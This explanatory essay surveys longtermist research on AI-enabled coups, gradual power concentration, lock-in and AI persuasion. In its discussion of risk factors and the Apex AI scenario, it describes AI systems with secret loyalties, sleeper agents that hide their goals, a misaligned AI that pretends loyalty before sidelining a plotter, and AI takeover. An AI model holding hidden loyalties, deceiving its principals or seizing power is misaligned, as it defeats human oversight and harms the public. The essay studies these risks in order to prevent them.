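# How effective altruists and longtermists weigh AI coups against gradual power concentration

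## The two routes, and why longtermists care about both

Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many are longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. One danger they discuss is that advanced AI could leave a few people in control of that future. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within effective altruism, uses the term "extreme power concentration" for a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future, by whatever route. Longtermists disagree about which route deserves more worry.

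One route is an AI-enabled coup, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of a state illegitimately. "Power grab" is a wider term that also covers seizures of other institutions. For example, an army might rely on autonomous weapons whose AI systems obey the president personally rather than the law. A president who lost an election could then stay in office by giving orders to the machines, without having to win over any officers. *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a problem profile by Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, includes this kind of faulty command structure among the paths to a military coup.

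The other route is gradual power concentration, in which a few humans come to hold most power through wealth, incentives and influence, with no single act of seizure. Hadshar described one such scenario in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States still holds elections, but the candidate who offers the best handouts wins, and voters accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, choose what gets investment and shape what people hear.

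The distinction between AI coups and gradual power concentration combines speed and intent, which don't always go together. A leader can deliberately dismantle courts and election rules over ten years, and competition that nobody directs could deprive most people of influence within two. Seizing one government might also leave coup leaders far from total control because, as Hadshar points out, no single institution makes all the important decisions today.

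### Concentration is not the same as disempowerment

People often confuse gradual power concentration with a third idea in the debate, gradual disempowerment, in which humans in general lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. It need not leave any human in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any coordinated power-seeking, because machines would become more competitive than humans in almost every role, including labour, decision-making, art and companionship.

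In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson observes that if AI did all the work and wages disappeared, the income would go by default to the human owners of capital. A small fraction of people would gain and most would lose, which would concentrate power. For humans as a whole to lose, AI systems would have to own the capital themselves or manage it in ways that fail its owners. Davidson finds that hard to picture unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't reliably pursue the goals its makers or users want. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

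That number is a guess from a post Davidson labels as very rough notes, and it relies on the assumption that people who hold formal power will keep real power. They might not. The British King, for example, decides very little of what the government does in his name. But the distinction doesn't depend on the number. Davidson also grants that the slow process isn't a disguised coup, even where it leaves an elite in power. The outcome is similar, but the elite got there by letting markets, competition and cultural change run their course.

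A claim that "gradual" risks can wait, or that they matter more than coups, is unclear unless the speaker specifies which gradual risk they mean. 80,000 Hours lists them separately, with extreme power concentration among its core problems and gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities".

Few people take part in this debate. Much of the research comes from Forethought, a non-profit that studies how to get through the transition to superintelligent AI. Davidson co-founded it, Hadshar works there, and the two wrote a report on AI-enabled coups with Lukas Finnveden. According to Forethought's *Donate* page, 80,000 Hours described Forethought's work as one of the main influences on its new problem ranking, which puts extreme power concentration second. Agreement between the two organisations is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent organisations would be. Much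 of the criticism appears on the EA Forum and LessWrong, discussion sites that effective altruists and people worried about AI use heavily.

### How a regime could last for millions of years

Tyrannies have so far ended, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted only twelve years. If that pattern holds, a longtermist might consider both routes terrible for the people who live through them but minor on the scale of millions of years. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest argument that the pattern could break. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and it doesn't assume anything smarter than that.

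They call an event lock-in if some important feature of the long-run future is notably uncertain before it and far fewer outcomes have any real chance afterwards. Human extinction would count, but they are particularly concerned with global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The argument that AGI makes this possible has three steps.

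The first step is that goals can survive without error. Writing preserves little of what its writers thought, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new moral dilemma. With AGI, a regime could store a whole mind, either an emulated human brain or an AI that has studied the regime's aims in detail, and consult it on hard cases. Copying protects the stored data. If each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption and the machine goes by the majority, three copies cut the chance of a wrong reading to about three in a million, and five copies to about one in a hundred million. To hold the error rate steady over a computation of *w* operations, the hardware needs to grow only in proportion to log *w*. These results assume that errors occur independently, but one meteor could destroy several copies at once, so the regime would also keep copies in many places. Finnveden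 and colleagues consider this step solid.

The second step is that AI institutions can carry out the goals faithfully. Here a regime faces the alignment problem, the unsolved problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals one intends. The authors argue that a dominant regime would face an easier version of it. Human-level systems would suffice, and their values would only need to be close enough to the rulers' own. The regime could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could forbid rivals from running anything faster.

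A system that keeps learning may still drift. To prevent this, a regime could often reset its systems to a tested state, have less-exposed copies supervise more-experienced ones, and have an untouched copy of the original judge unfamiliar cases. It could also forbid lines of thought that kept causing trouble and, at the extreme, halt philosophy and technology altogether. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are less certain of this step than of the other two. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. If alignment fails, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, not a return to ordinary politics.

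The third step is that a dominant institution can prevent disruption. "Dominant" here means that the institution has uncontested military and economic superiority, at least for a time, and tries to keep it. Natural disasters pose little threat to an institution with backups across the planet and power sources that don't need the sun. Human opponents lose the leverage of a strike, because AI systems do all the regime's essential work. They could still attempt sabotage, but the regime could watch for it, in the extreme case by assigning one AI to each person.

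In 2022, about $10 an hour rented eight Nvidia chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or more. Using that much computing power to watch one person around the clock would cost about $88,000 a year, several times what the average person in the world produces. Universal surveillance would therefore require much cheaper computing or a much richer world, and the authors expect both. They also think a regime could manage with far less surveillance, as long as it kept others from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power or leaving for space. They call this step solid too, with cybersecurity as their main uncertainty and alien civilisations as the main exception.

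They are most confident that a regime could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. To last trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth before the sun destroys the planet. Setting aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for that long, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least roughly 20%.

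### What the lock-in argument leaves open

These claims are about what is feasible, so the 20% figure is not the chance of a trillion-year dictatorship. Finnveden and colleagues say little about whether anyone would choose to set up a permanent institution whose goal they couldn't later change, and they allow that perhaps almost no humans would.

They also start with dominance already in place. In their summary, a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution, which is neither a coup nor a gradual concentration of power. They discuss coups as something that used to bring regimes down, and argue that a regime that no longer depends on human soldiers can't lose them to a plotter.

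Later work loosens even the requirement of worldwide dominance. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill restates the argument with an AI that enforces a constitution, and adds that a single country could use such an AI within its own borders. The result would last indefinitely if that country later came to dominate the world or could stably keep a share of global power. Two rival states could also bind themselves by a treaty that their automated armies enforce.

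The regime also doesn't need to be permanent from its first day. Finnveden and colleagues describe rulers who at first secure only enough stability to last a few decades, then extend it to a few hundred years while they improve the technology and settle their values. Lock-in might not happen at any one moment. The world's values might even stabilise without much deliberate effort if people stopped ageing, no disruptive technology remained to be invented, and AI could serve any goal easily and equally well.

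The authors don't draw this inference, but if permanence depends on dominance and not on how it was gained, we can't use the prospect of permanent rule to judge which route is worse. A few families who own the automated economy, and through it the automated army, could use every method described above just as well as a junta could. The comparison has to rest on how likely each route is to lead to dominance, how few people end up holding it and what they want, and the chances of stopping them along the way.

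On the same reading, gradual stability means that the last chance to reverse a slow concentration of power could pass unnoticed, even though some people expect a slow route to give plenty of warning. It also means that a coup might not settle the future overnight, as some think it would, because the new rulers could still lose power in the decades that follow.

### Four ways to concentrate power

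An intelligence explosion is very rapid AI progress that results when AI systems do the work of improving AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write that AI will more likely than not compress a century of technological progress into a decade. The "grand challenges" they expect from this include four mechanisms that concentrate power.

The first mechanism is loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies. Even a dictator needs people to run the state and put down uprisings, and those people can desert. Replacing them with AI that follows the dictator's orders would remove that risk. This helps a ruler keep power at least as much as gain it, so it would be useful to one who took power by either route.

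The coup route is a military power grab. Plotters could take over an automated army through political subversion, backdoors, hidden instructions from insiders, or cyberattack. They might be a foreign enemy, staff at the company that built the systems, or sitting politicians. A company at the technological frontier might instead build a new force.

Economic concentration is slower than a coup and needs no plot. As labour's share of income shrinks, more goes to the owners of capital and land, whose holdings are already far more unequal than incomes, and people can no longer catch up by working hard. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if growth is super-exponential, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising, a small lead widens even when everyone follows the same path. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio between two economies growing at the same rate stays constant. Suppose instead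 that output *x* grows according to d*x*/d*t* = *x*², and that one economy starts at 1 and another at 1.1. By the time the first reaches 10, the second has reached 110, so an economy that started 10% larger is now 11 times as large.

The fourth mechanism is first-mover advantage. A leading company or country could buy up rare minerals and the best sites for power generation, put solar farms on the high seas or in space, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape regulation in its own favour while it still has the influence. Much of this could be legal. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that whoever grabs resources in space first could come to dominate everyone else without taking military action or making anyone poorer in absolute terms.

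MacAskill and Moorhouse thus put the fast and slow routes under one heading. They put gradual disempowerment under another, "new competitive pressures", with races to the bottom and blackmail. Drawing on the work of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, they discuss it as a form of value erosion in which people voluntarily hand over one function after another to more competent AI, and the combined effect is that humans gradually lose control. This grouping fits the distinction between a few humans gaining power and all humans losing it.

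MacAskill and Moorhouse do not rank the four mechanisms. When they discuss which challenges society can postpone, they treat concentration of power as a single item. They come closest to a ranking when they remark that a human seizure of power would seem to come earlier than an AI takeover, since AI systems would find a takeover easier with the help of willing humans who already hold some power. They are comparing human plotters with AI systems there, and do not say whether the plotters are more dangerous than the slow accumulation of wealth.

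## The case for ranking AI coups first

Nobody has ever been able to seize a country alone, because soldiers, officials and workers can all refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this limit. They think one person could stage a coup without human accomplices, even in an established democracy, by using AI that can control robots and outperform the best human experts at things like weapons design, political strategy and hacking.

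Davidson told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, though mostly outside mature democracies. Soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal to the country's institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. An automated army would have that protection against coups only if someone designed it in.

### How AI could replace accomplices

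Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors, one of which is AI that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI, whether or not they plan to seize power. They also have legitimate authority, so it is hard to specify when a system should refuse their orders. In one of their scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a stand-off with a rival power. The robots must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which takes priority.

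In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said that an army of robots obeying only the president would clearly go against the spirit of the US Constitution. But he wasn't confident that the text would forbid it, because the drafters never considered the possibility.

A plotter wouldn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the remaining forces stayed out of the way. Davidson suggested that 10% of military AI systems could be enough if they were loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Making inaction the default for these systems would therefore help a coup, even though it sounds safe.

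Another risk factor is secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about the leaders of AI companies. Once AI does the research, a chief executive could arrange a secret loyalty without any employee knowing, and each generation of systems could pass it on to the next. The loyalty might also spread from a company's systems to an army's. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. This shows that hidden goals are possible, but in April 2025 Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar still considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover. They warn that secret loyalties in more advanced AI could be extremely hard to detect, though detection methods will improve too. Auditors might still miss a secret loyalty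 if their AI is weaker than the company's.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading AI companies, and a government might merge the rest for security reasons. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow quickly. As AI replaced researchers within the leading company, fewer people would need access to the best systems. Davidson expects that the computers used to develop such systems could run hundreds of millions of copies, each at least as good as a top human expert. A leader who secretly diverted 1% of that computing power would have the equivalent of a million talented people planning a coup.

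These factors reinforce each other. Someone with exclusive access to the best AI could use its advice to get loyal systems adopted, or its technical skill to hide their loyalty from inspectors. After the coup, the new ruler could replace even close allies with machines. If the country led the world in AI, the ruler might also dominate other countries and then use lock-in methods to hold power indefinitely.

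Davidson thinks a coup probably won't happen, because power is widely spread today and almost everyone who has some of it would lose out. In a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, his rough guess was that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. Ignoring AI, he would have said about 2% based on current political trends. When 80,000 Hours asked him for a number, he would only say that he wasn't confident the chance was below 1%. The case for putting coups first therefore depends heavily on how bad a successful one would be.

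### The comparison with AI takeover

Effective altruists have long worried about AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power for themselves. Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups come second to AI takeover in importance, but that an extra person would probably do more good working on coups, because so few people do. A grant-maker at Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, commented on *New 80k problem profile*, the forum post in which Hadshar introduced her profile for 80,000 Hours. The commenter considered the risk of extreme power concentration equal to or greater than that of AI takeover, and hoped ten times as many people would be working on it by 2027. The comment covered power concentration by any route, so it doesn't support ranking coups above slower routes.

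The similarity between AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups supports Davidson's ranking. In both, people build AI that is capable of seizing power. In a takeover, the AI has goals its makers didn't intend and seizes power for itself, while in a coup, a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them. The AI could use the same weapons, hacking and political manoeuvres in either case. Someone who finds a takeover plausible therefore already accepts much of what a coup would require.

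The motive for an AI coup is also uncontroversial. Davidson contrasted coups with AI-assisted bioterrorism on the AXRP podcast. He argued that very few people want to kill everyone, and powerful people have strong reasons to stop them, whereas many people want more power and some of them will control the most advanced AI.

Solving the alignment problem would prevent an AI takeover but not a coup, because a plotter could use well-aligned AI. A coup could also happen if the problem weren't solved. A plotter who knew that AI was unreliable would be foolish to trust it with an army, but one who wrongly believed it was loyal might go ahead. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned system could pretend to serve such a person, help them into power and later push them aside. Coups could therefore make AI takeover more likely.

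Davidson has even suggested that a human seizing the world might be worse than an AI doing so. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), he argues that current AI systems are kinder and more honest than most people, and that developers can monitor and correct AI during training far more closely than society can monitor people. An AI takeover would show that this training had at least partly failed, but a person who takes over the world is also unlikely to be typical, and is more likely than an AI to act out of sadism or revenge.

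Some LessWrong readers disagreed. One thought the post's arguments favoured human takeover, though with significant uncertainty. Another argued that AI would have worse values if developers trained it mostly by rewarding success at tasks. Davidson accepts that such training could produce AI that wastes much of the future. His conclusion depends on guesses about the values of systems that don't exist yet, and the case for working on coups doesn't need it. His conclusion also leaves open whether coups are worse than gradual concentration of power.

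### Why one ruler might be worse than many

In one sentence of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson says he finds AI-enabled coups more concerning than gradual disempowerment because they lead to more extreme concentration of power. This favours working on coups only if coups would leave fewer rulers than the gradual route and having fewer rulers would be worse.

Davidson told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that ten rulers would be much better than one because they would hold a wider range of moral views, have to compromise, and talk through their decisions, according to the transcript from The Cognitive Revolution. He still considered ten rulers "very bad" and a hundred "pretty bad".

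The number of rulers doesn't matter by itself, though. Suppose one person in a thousand would use the world's resources well. If a randomly chosen person gets everything, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all of it is used well. If a million random people get equal shares and never cooperate, about a thousandth of it is used well. If value is proportional to the resources used well, the two arrangements have the same expected value. A single ruler is worse in expectation only if that ruler is likely to be worse than a random person, or if a larger group would achieve things that its members wouldn't achieve separately.

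Davidson told 80,000 Hours that people who seize power are unusually likely to be psychopathic, narcissistic, sadistic or Machiavellian. This is a reason to fear coups more than gradual concentration, even if both leave the same number of people in charge, since someone can inherit shares in an AI company without ever wanting to rule. But Davidson also argues in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* that ruthless people often harm others to get ahead, and that a secure ruler with limitless wealth would have less reason to do so. This counterargument applies much less to rulers who enjoy cruelty for its own sake.

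### Could a ruler learn to do good?

A dictator with superintelligent advisers might think carefully about morality and end up governing well. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the *Better Futures* series, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts held this view. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* defends a version of it, using "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV) to mean roughly what someone would want after thinking for long enough under ideal conditions. The essay argues that we tend to overestimate how evil powerful foreigners are, and that a person's bad deeds are weak evidence of what they would want after an enormous amount of reflection, though it grants that some correlation remains.

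Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead most people to the same good values. If there are objective moral truths, many may seem strange to us. A ruler could learn them and not care, or avoid learning them to keep doing as they liked. If there are no such truths, there is little reason to expect people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways to end up agreeing. Even two people who decided to create as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences are happiest and what kind of mind should have them.

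A ruler might also refuse to reflect. Politicians today tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it. Davidson similarly said, in the Future of Life Institute interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, that dictators could program their AI advisers to keep agreeing with them.

These doubts apply to a thousand rulers as much as to one, since each of them might also reflect badly or not at all. But a larger group is more likely to include at least a few people with good values, and those people could bargain with the rest.

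### How many rulers does moral trade need?

One commenter on *New 80k problem profile* thinks the risk from power concentration largely disappears because selfish wants are easy to satisfy. Someone who owns a thousand galaxies has little personal use for another, so even a weak desire to help others could decide what happens to most of the galaxies. People who care about preventing suffering could also pay those who are indifferent to it. Philosophers call this moral trade, an exchange people make because each side thinks it improves the world.

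Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that very rich people would spend most of their wealth on whatever they never tire of, but they point out that this needn't be altruistic. A ruler might always want another shrine to themselves or more galaxies than a rival. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is weak evidence, because nobody today is rich enough to have run out of selfish things to buy. The commenter's point about moral trade is a reason to prefer many rulers to one, since moral trade requires someone to trade with.

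Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from February 2026, gives an example of how large the benefits could be. In it, a million people own one galaxy each. They can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with something everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values copies of themselves a thousand times as much as the shared good, and doesn't value other people's copies at all. Acting alone, everyone makes copies. If they all agree to produce the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes them a thousand times better off by their own standards.

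By the same arithmetic, the deal is worthwhile only if there are enough rulers. Suppose *N* rulers divide the million galaxies equally, and each values copies of themselves *k* times as much as the shared good. Measured in galaxies of the shared good, each ruler gets *k* × 1,000,000/*N* from making copies and 1,000,000 from a deal that includes everyone, so the deal is better only if *N* is greater than *k*. If *k* is 1,000, a hundred rulers would each get 10 million from making copies and only 1 million from the deal, so they would turn it down, as a dictator would.

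This is in tension with Davidson's claim that ten or a hundred rulers would be much better than one. Forethought considers values of *k* in the thousands or millions quite plausible, and values in the billions somewhat plausible. If so, power might need to be spread across thousands, millions or even billions of people for this kind of trade to happen. A coup would then be much worse than a gradual process that left millions with a real share of power. A few hundred magnates might be only slightly better than a dictator, mainly because they might be less ruthless and could discuss their decisions.

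Spreading power among many owners isn't enough unless they can cooperate. Each owner would rather keep making copies of themselves and let everyone else contribute to the shared good. The usual solution is a government that can tax everyone, and Forethought found no voluntary arrangement that easily replaces it. A million owners whom no government could tax might therefore use their galaxies as selfishly as a dictator would.

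The result also depends on what people want. If everyone spends a fixed share of their wealth on shared causes whatever the benefits, the number of rulers makes no difference. If people want only a limited amount for themselves, one ruler may do better than a million, because one person's wants use up fewer resources. A dictator with no one on Earth to trade with might still fund the shared good if they accepted an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The idea is that if the universe contains many distant minds that reason alike, one mind's choice of the shared good is evidence that the others will choose it too.

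Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that someone could bargain for concessions by threatening to create things that others find terrible, such as large numbers of suffering animals. If people carried out even a few of these threats, the future could lose much of its value. A sole ruler would have no rivals on Earth to threaten or be threatened by, so the benefits of having many rulers depend on limiting such threats.

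### Would a single ruler need to seize power?

Some people defend concentrated power as the only way to stop an AI takeover. A single AI project, for example, wouldn't have to cut corners on safety to stay ahead of competitors. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup is much more likely with only one leading project, and advise governments to avoid centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Even then, several independent bodies could oversee the project, so centralisation wouldn't require putting one person in charge.

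The remaining premise is that coups would leave fewer people in charge than gradual concentration would. Hadshar says in *New 80k problem profile* that it is hard to end up with one person in charge without a power grab. This seems plausible, since wealth can become very concentrated and still have many owners, while a coup leader could use AI in place of fellow plotters. She concludes that if the main danger is a single ruler who is eccentric or never reflects on morality, power grabs look like the most important route.

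Hadshar doesn't rely heavily on that argument. She calls it "galaxy-brained" and says her worry comes more from common sense and a dislike of a universe with one dominant actor. She also thinks a power grab may be easier to prevent early, while it still looks like a gradual erosion of checks and balances, than once it looks like a power grab.

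## The case for giving gradual and combined routes equal weight

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours published *AI-enabled power grabs*, a problem profile that covered only power grabs and drew largely on the report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. It discussed coups by AI developers and military plotters, as well as political leaders who use AI surveillance and policing to crush opponents. By December 2025, 80,000 Hours had updated it to Hadshar's profile on extreme power concentration, which also covers how power could concentrate without anyone seizing it.

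In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gave two reasons for the change. The first was that she thought a profile about coups was too "spicy". Stopping extreme power concentration will probably take a broad coalition, and people may oppose safeguards they come to see as left-wing or right-wing. Her second reason was that she had become more concerned about dynamics other than coups. Since the wording was a significant part of her decision, the new title is only weak evidence that she or 80,000 Hours thinks coups are less dangerous than before. She describes her disagreement with Davidson as one of degree. Both think wealth and information matter, but she gives them more weight.

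### How the routes could combine

Hadshar's profile describes three dynamics: power grabs, economic forces and epistemic interference. Economic forces could make some people or organisations rich enough to sway or bypass existing institutions. Epistemic interference is the erosion, deliberate or not, of people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate in response. 80,000 Hours is most worried about combinations of the three. Whoever seizes a leading company or a government can get rich more easily and control what people hear. Great wealth buys political influence, which helps to prepare a power grab, and a confused public is less able to stop either the power grab or the concentration of wealth.

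Hadshar illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 its AI matches human scientists at AI research, and an intelligence explosion follows. Chinese competitors are only months behind, so the US government merges American AI development into one classified project under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

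By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models forecast collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. The council's AI systems all run on Apex technology and subtly favour Apex, but less advanced AI can't detect this. AI advisers tell citizens who ask about the merger that it is in the national interest. By 2035 the executives could seize control of the council, but they don't need to, because their AI systems already steer every major decision in their favour.

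It is hard to say whether this is a coup. The council's AI has something close to a secret loyalty, but the executives never seize anything, and they get much of their power from money, a technological lead and control over information. Removing any one of these might have changed the ending. A president who didn't depend on the companies for revenue could have risked a fight with them, and one with independent advisers might have noticed that the forecasts were biased. If the dynamics combine like this, there may be no clear answer to which one matters most.

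A made-up story can't show how likely such a combination is, though. Feedback can also work in people's favour. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson questioned a similar claim that losses of economic, cultural and political influence reinforce each other. He asked why the three wouldn't keep each other in good shape, given that they start out that way.

The experts that 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which dynamic matters most. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar says she wishes people better understood the relative importance of these dynamics. She allows that they might be similarly important, or that one might matter far more than the others. Her case for giving the routes similar weight is therefore based on uncertainty and on how the routes interact, since she has no estimate showing that they are equally dangerous.

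### The intelligence curse

Governments have selfish reasons to look after their citizens. Healthy, contented people do more work, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, a government could neglect its citizens without losing revenue. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse, by analogy with the "resource curse" in countries that depend on oil or diamonds.

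Norway has a lot of oil and is still a healthy democracy. Hadshar discussed two possible explanations with 80,000 Hours. Norway may have been safe because it had strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrived, in which case today's democracies might survive AI as well. Or it may have been safe because it depends less on oil. Hadshar estimated from memory that oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea, where the ruling family treats the state's income as its own. She expects that nearly all revenue will eventually come from AI, which would make every country more dependent on AI than Equatorial Guinea is on oil.

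Oil shares vary from year to year and between Gulf states, so these numbers give only a rough ordering. We can't tell from them which explanation is right, because Norway has both stronger institutions and a lower oil share. The comparison is a reason to doubt that democracies are safe, but only weak evidence that they will fail.

Citizens might keep their political power even if they produce little, because most people now think citizens deserve it. Retired and unemployed people produce little, and they can already vote in rich democracies. Hadshar agrees that ideals matter, but she doesn't want to rely on them, because most of the world's people don't live in democracies and beliefs could change quickly once AI produces much of what people read. She also expects governments to redistribute some of the new wealth, at least within rich countries. But people living on handouts can't go on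 strike, so they would have little protection if the government stopped being generous.

Ordinary workers might temporarily have more power. If AI automates office work before manual work, wages for manual jobs could rise for a while. Hadshar thinks people could use this period to strengthen their institutions.

### Outgrowing the world

A company or country could also come to dominate by growing much faster than everyone else. Suppose it starts with 1% of world output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. After *t* years its share is

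2^*t* / (2^*t* + 99 × 1.03^*t*).

It passes half of world output in year 7 and 99% in year 14. It doesn't have to conquer anyone, and everyone else is by then about 50% richer than at the start.

The calculation assumes that nothing interrupts the doubling. By year 14, this actor alone would produce about 160 times as much as the whole world does at the start. It also assumes that nobody catches up. If everyone else copied the technology after five years and then grew at the same rate, the leader's share would stay at about 22%.

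80,000 Hours gives four conditions for outgrowing the world. The actor must start with more than half of world output, which the actor in the example does not have. It must accept lower output in the short term, because it would give up some gains from trade. It must stop its technology from spreading, which takes tight internal coordination. Finally, its members can't be too worried about setting a precedent, since a faction that came to hold most of the actor's resources might later outgrow the other members in the same way.

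No country today has more than about a quarter of world output, and Walmart, the company with the highest revenue, takes in about 0.6%. But roughly half of world output, or $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI replaced nearly all human labour, a company with a monopoly on AI might collect about half of world output. In the Apex story, the US economy triples while other countries stagnate. If the United States began with a quarter of world output, it would end up with half, about the share at which a country could start to outgrow the world.

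One commenter on *New 80k problem profile* thought Hadshar had missed the most important economic argument, that AGI will greatly increase economies of scale. Human organisations become hard to coordinate as they grow, whereas copies of one AI might work together at any scale. Hadshar doubted this, suggesting that a mix of specialised systems might do better than copies of a single system, which could be less inventive and could all fail at once. She also argued that economies of scale wouldn't make any one country dominant if many had similar AI, so they would lead to extreme concentration only if someone already had much better AI than everyone else.

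An actor that outgrew the rest of the world economically might still contain millions of people with a say in its decisions. For a handful of people to end up in charge, the actor would already have to be very centralised, or someone would have to seize power within it later. A coup could therefore be the last step of a mostly economic process.

### Epistemic interference and the evidence on persuasion

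Epistemic interference can happen without propaganda. Companies and governments might keep their most capable AI secret, or events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. People could also come to rely on AI advisers that favour the companies that made them, even if nobody intended that. Deliberate persuasion would make this worse. 80,000 Hours doubts that epistemic interference would produce extreme power concentration by itself. Hadshar still thinks it might matter a great deal, because people who can't make sense of events would probably lose every other contest too. But when she wrote the profile, she found surprisingly little research on how this would happen.

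*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence on persuasion from four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved them about 13 points more than a non-political chat did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points more, even though they had chosen the issues and the researchers had paid them to prepare. Coaching against the AI didn't significantly improve the debaters' results.

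AI seems to persuade better than people by making more claims. When the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. In another experiment, AI and professional fundraisers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and the fundraisers by about 7p.

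Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, a new request for donations showed no detectable effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to a biased AI adviser. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion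 moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument they didn't ask for.

Similarly, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of AI persuasion working in the real world, even though any campaign or intelligence agency can now use AI that beats the best human persuaders in studies.

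These results count against the idea that a company could quietly use an everyday chatbot to turn the public against views it already holds. They are less relevant to the Apex story, in which people ask for advice about a merger they may have no opinion on, and every source they consult leans the same way for years. The experiments also didn't test secrecy or the advice that officials rely on. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that journalists and the Supreme Court may be more important checks on power than the general public, and she expects such people to need AI to keep up with events.

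Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that even if everyone could use the best persuasive AI, its makers could decide which positions it argues for. But cheap persuasion might help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

### Would the slow route leave anyone in charge?

If Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues are right about gradual disempowerment, even the rich and powerful might not end up in charge. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson expects the gradual route to leave a few people in charge unless AI is misaligned, because the owners of capital would keep their income.

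He argued that these owners could have AI invest their money for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running them, since companies can quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI earnings. People with money would still decide which culture sells, even if AI produced all of it. He also saw no reason why the few dozen people running the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control, since honest AI advisers could warn them.

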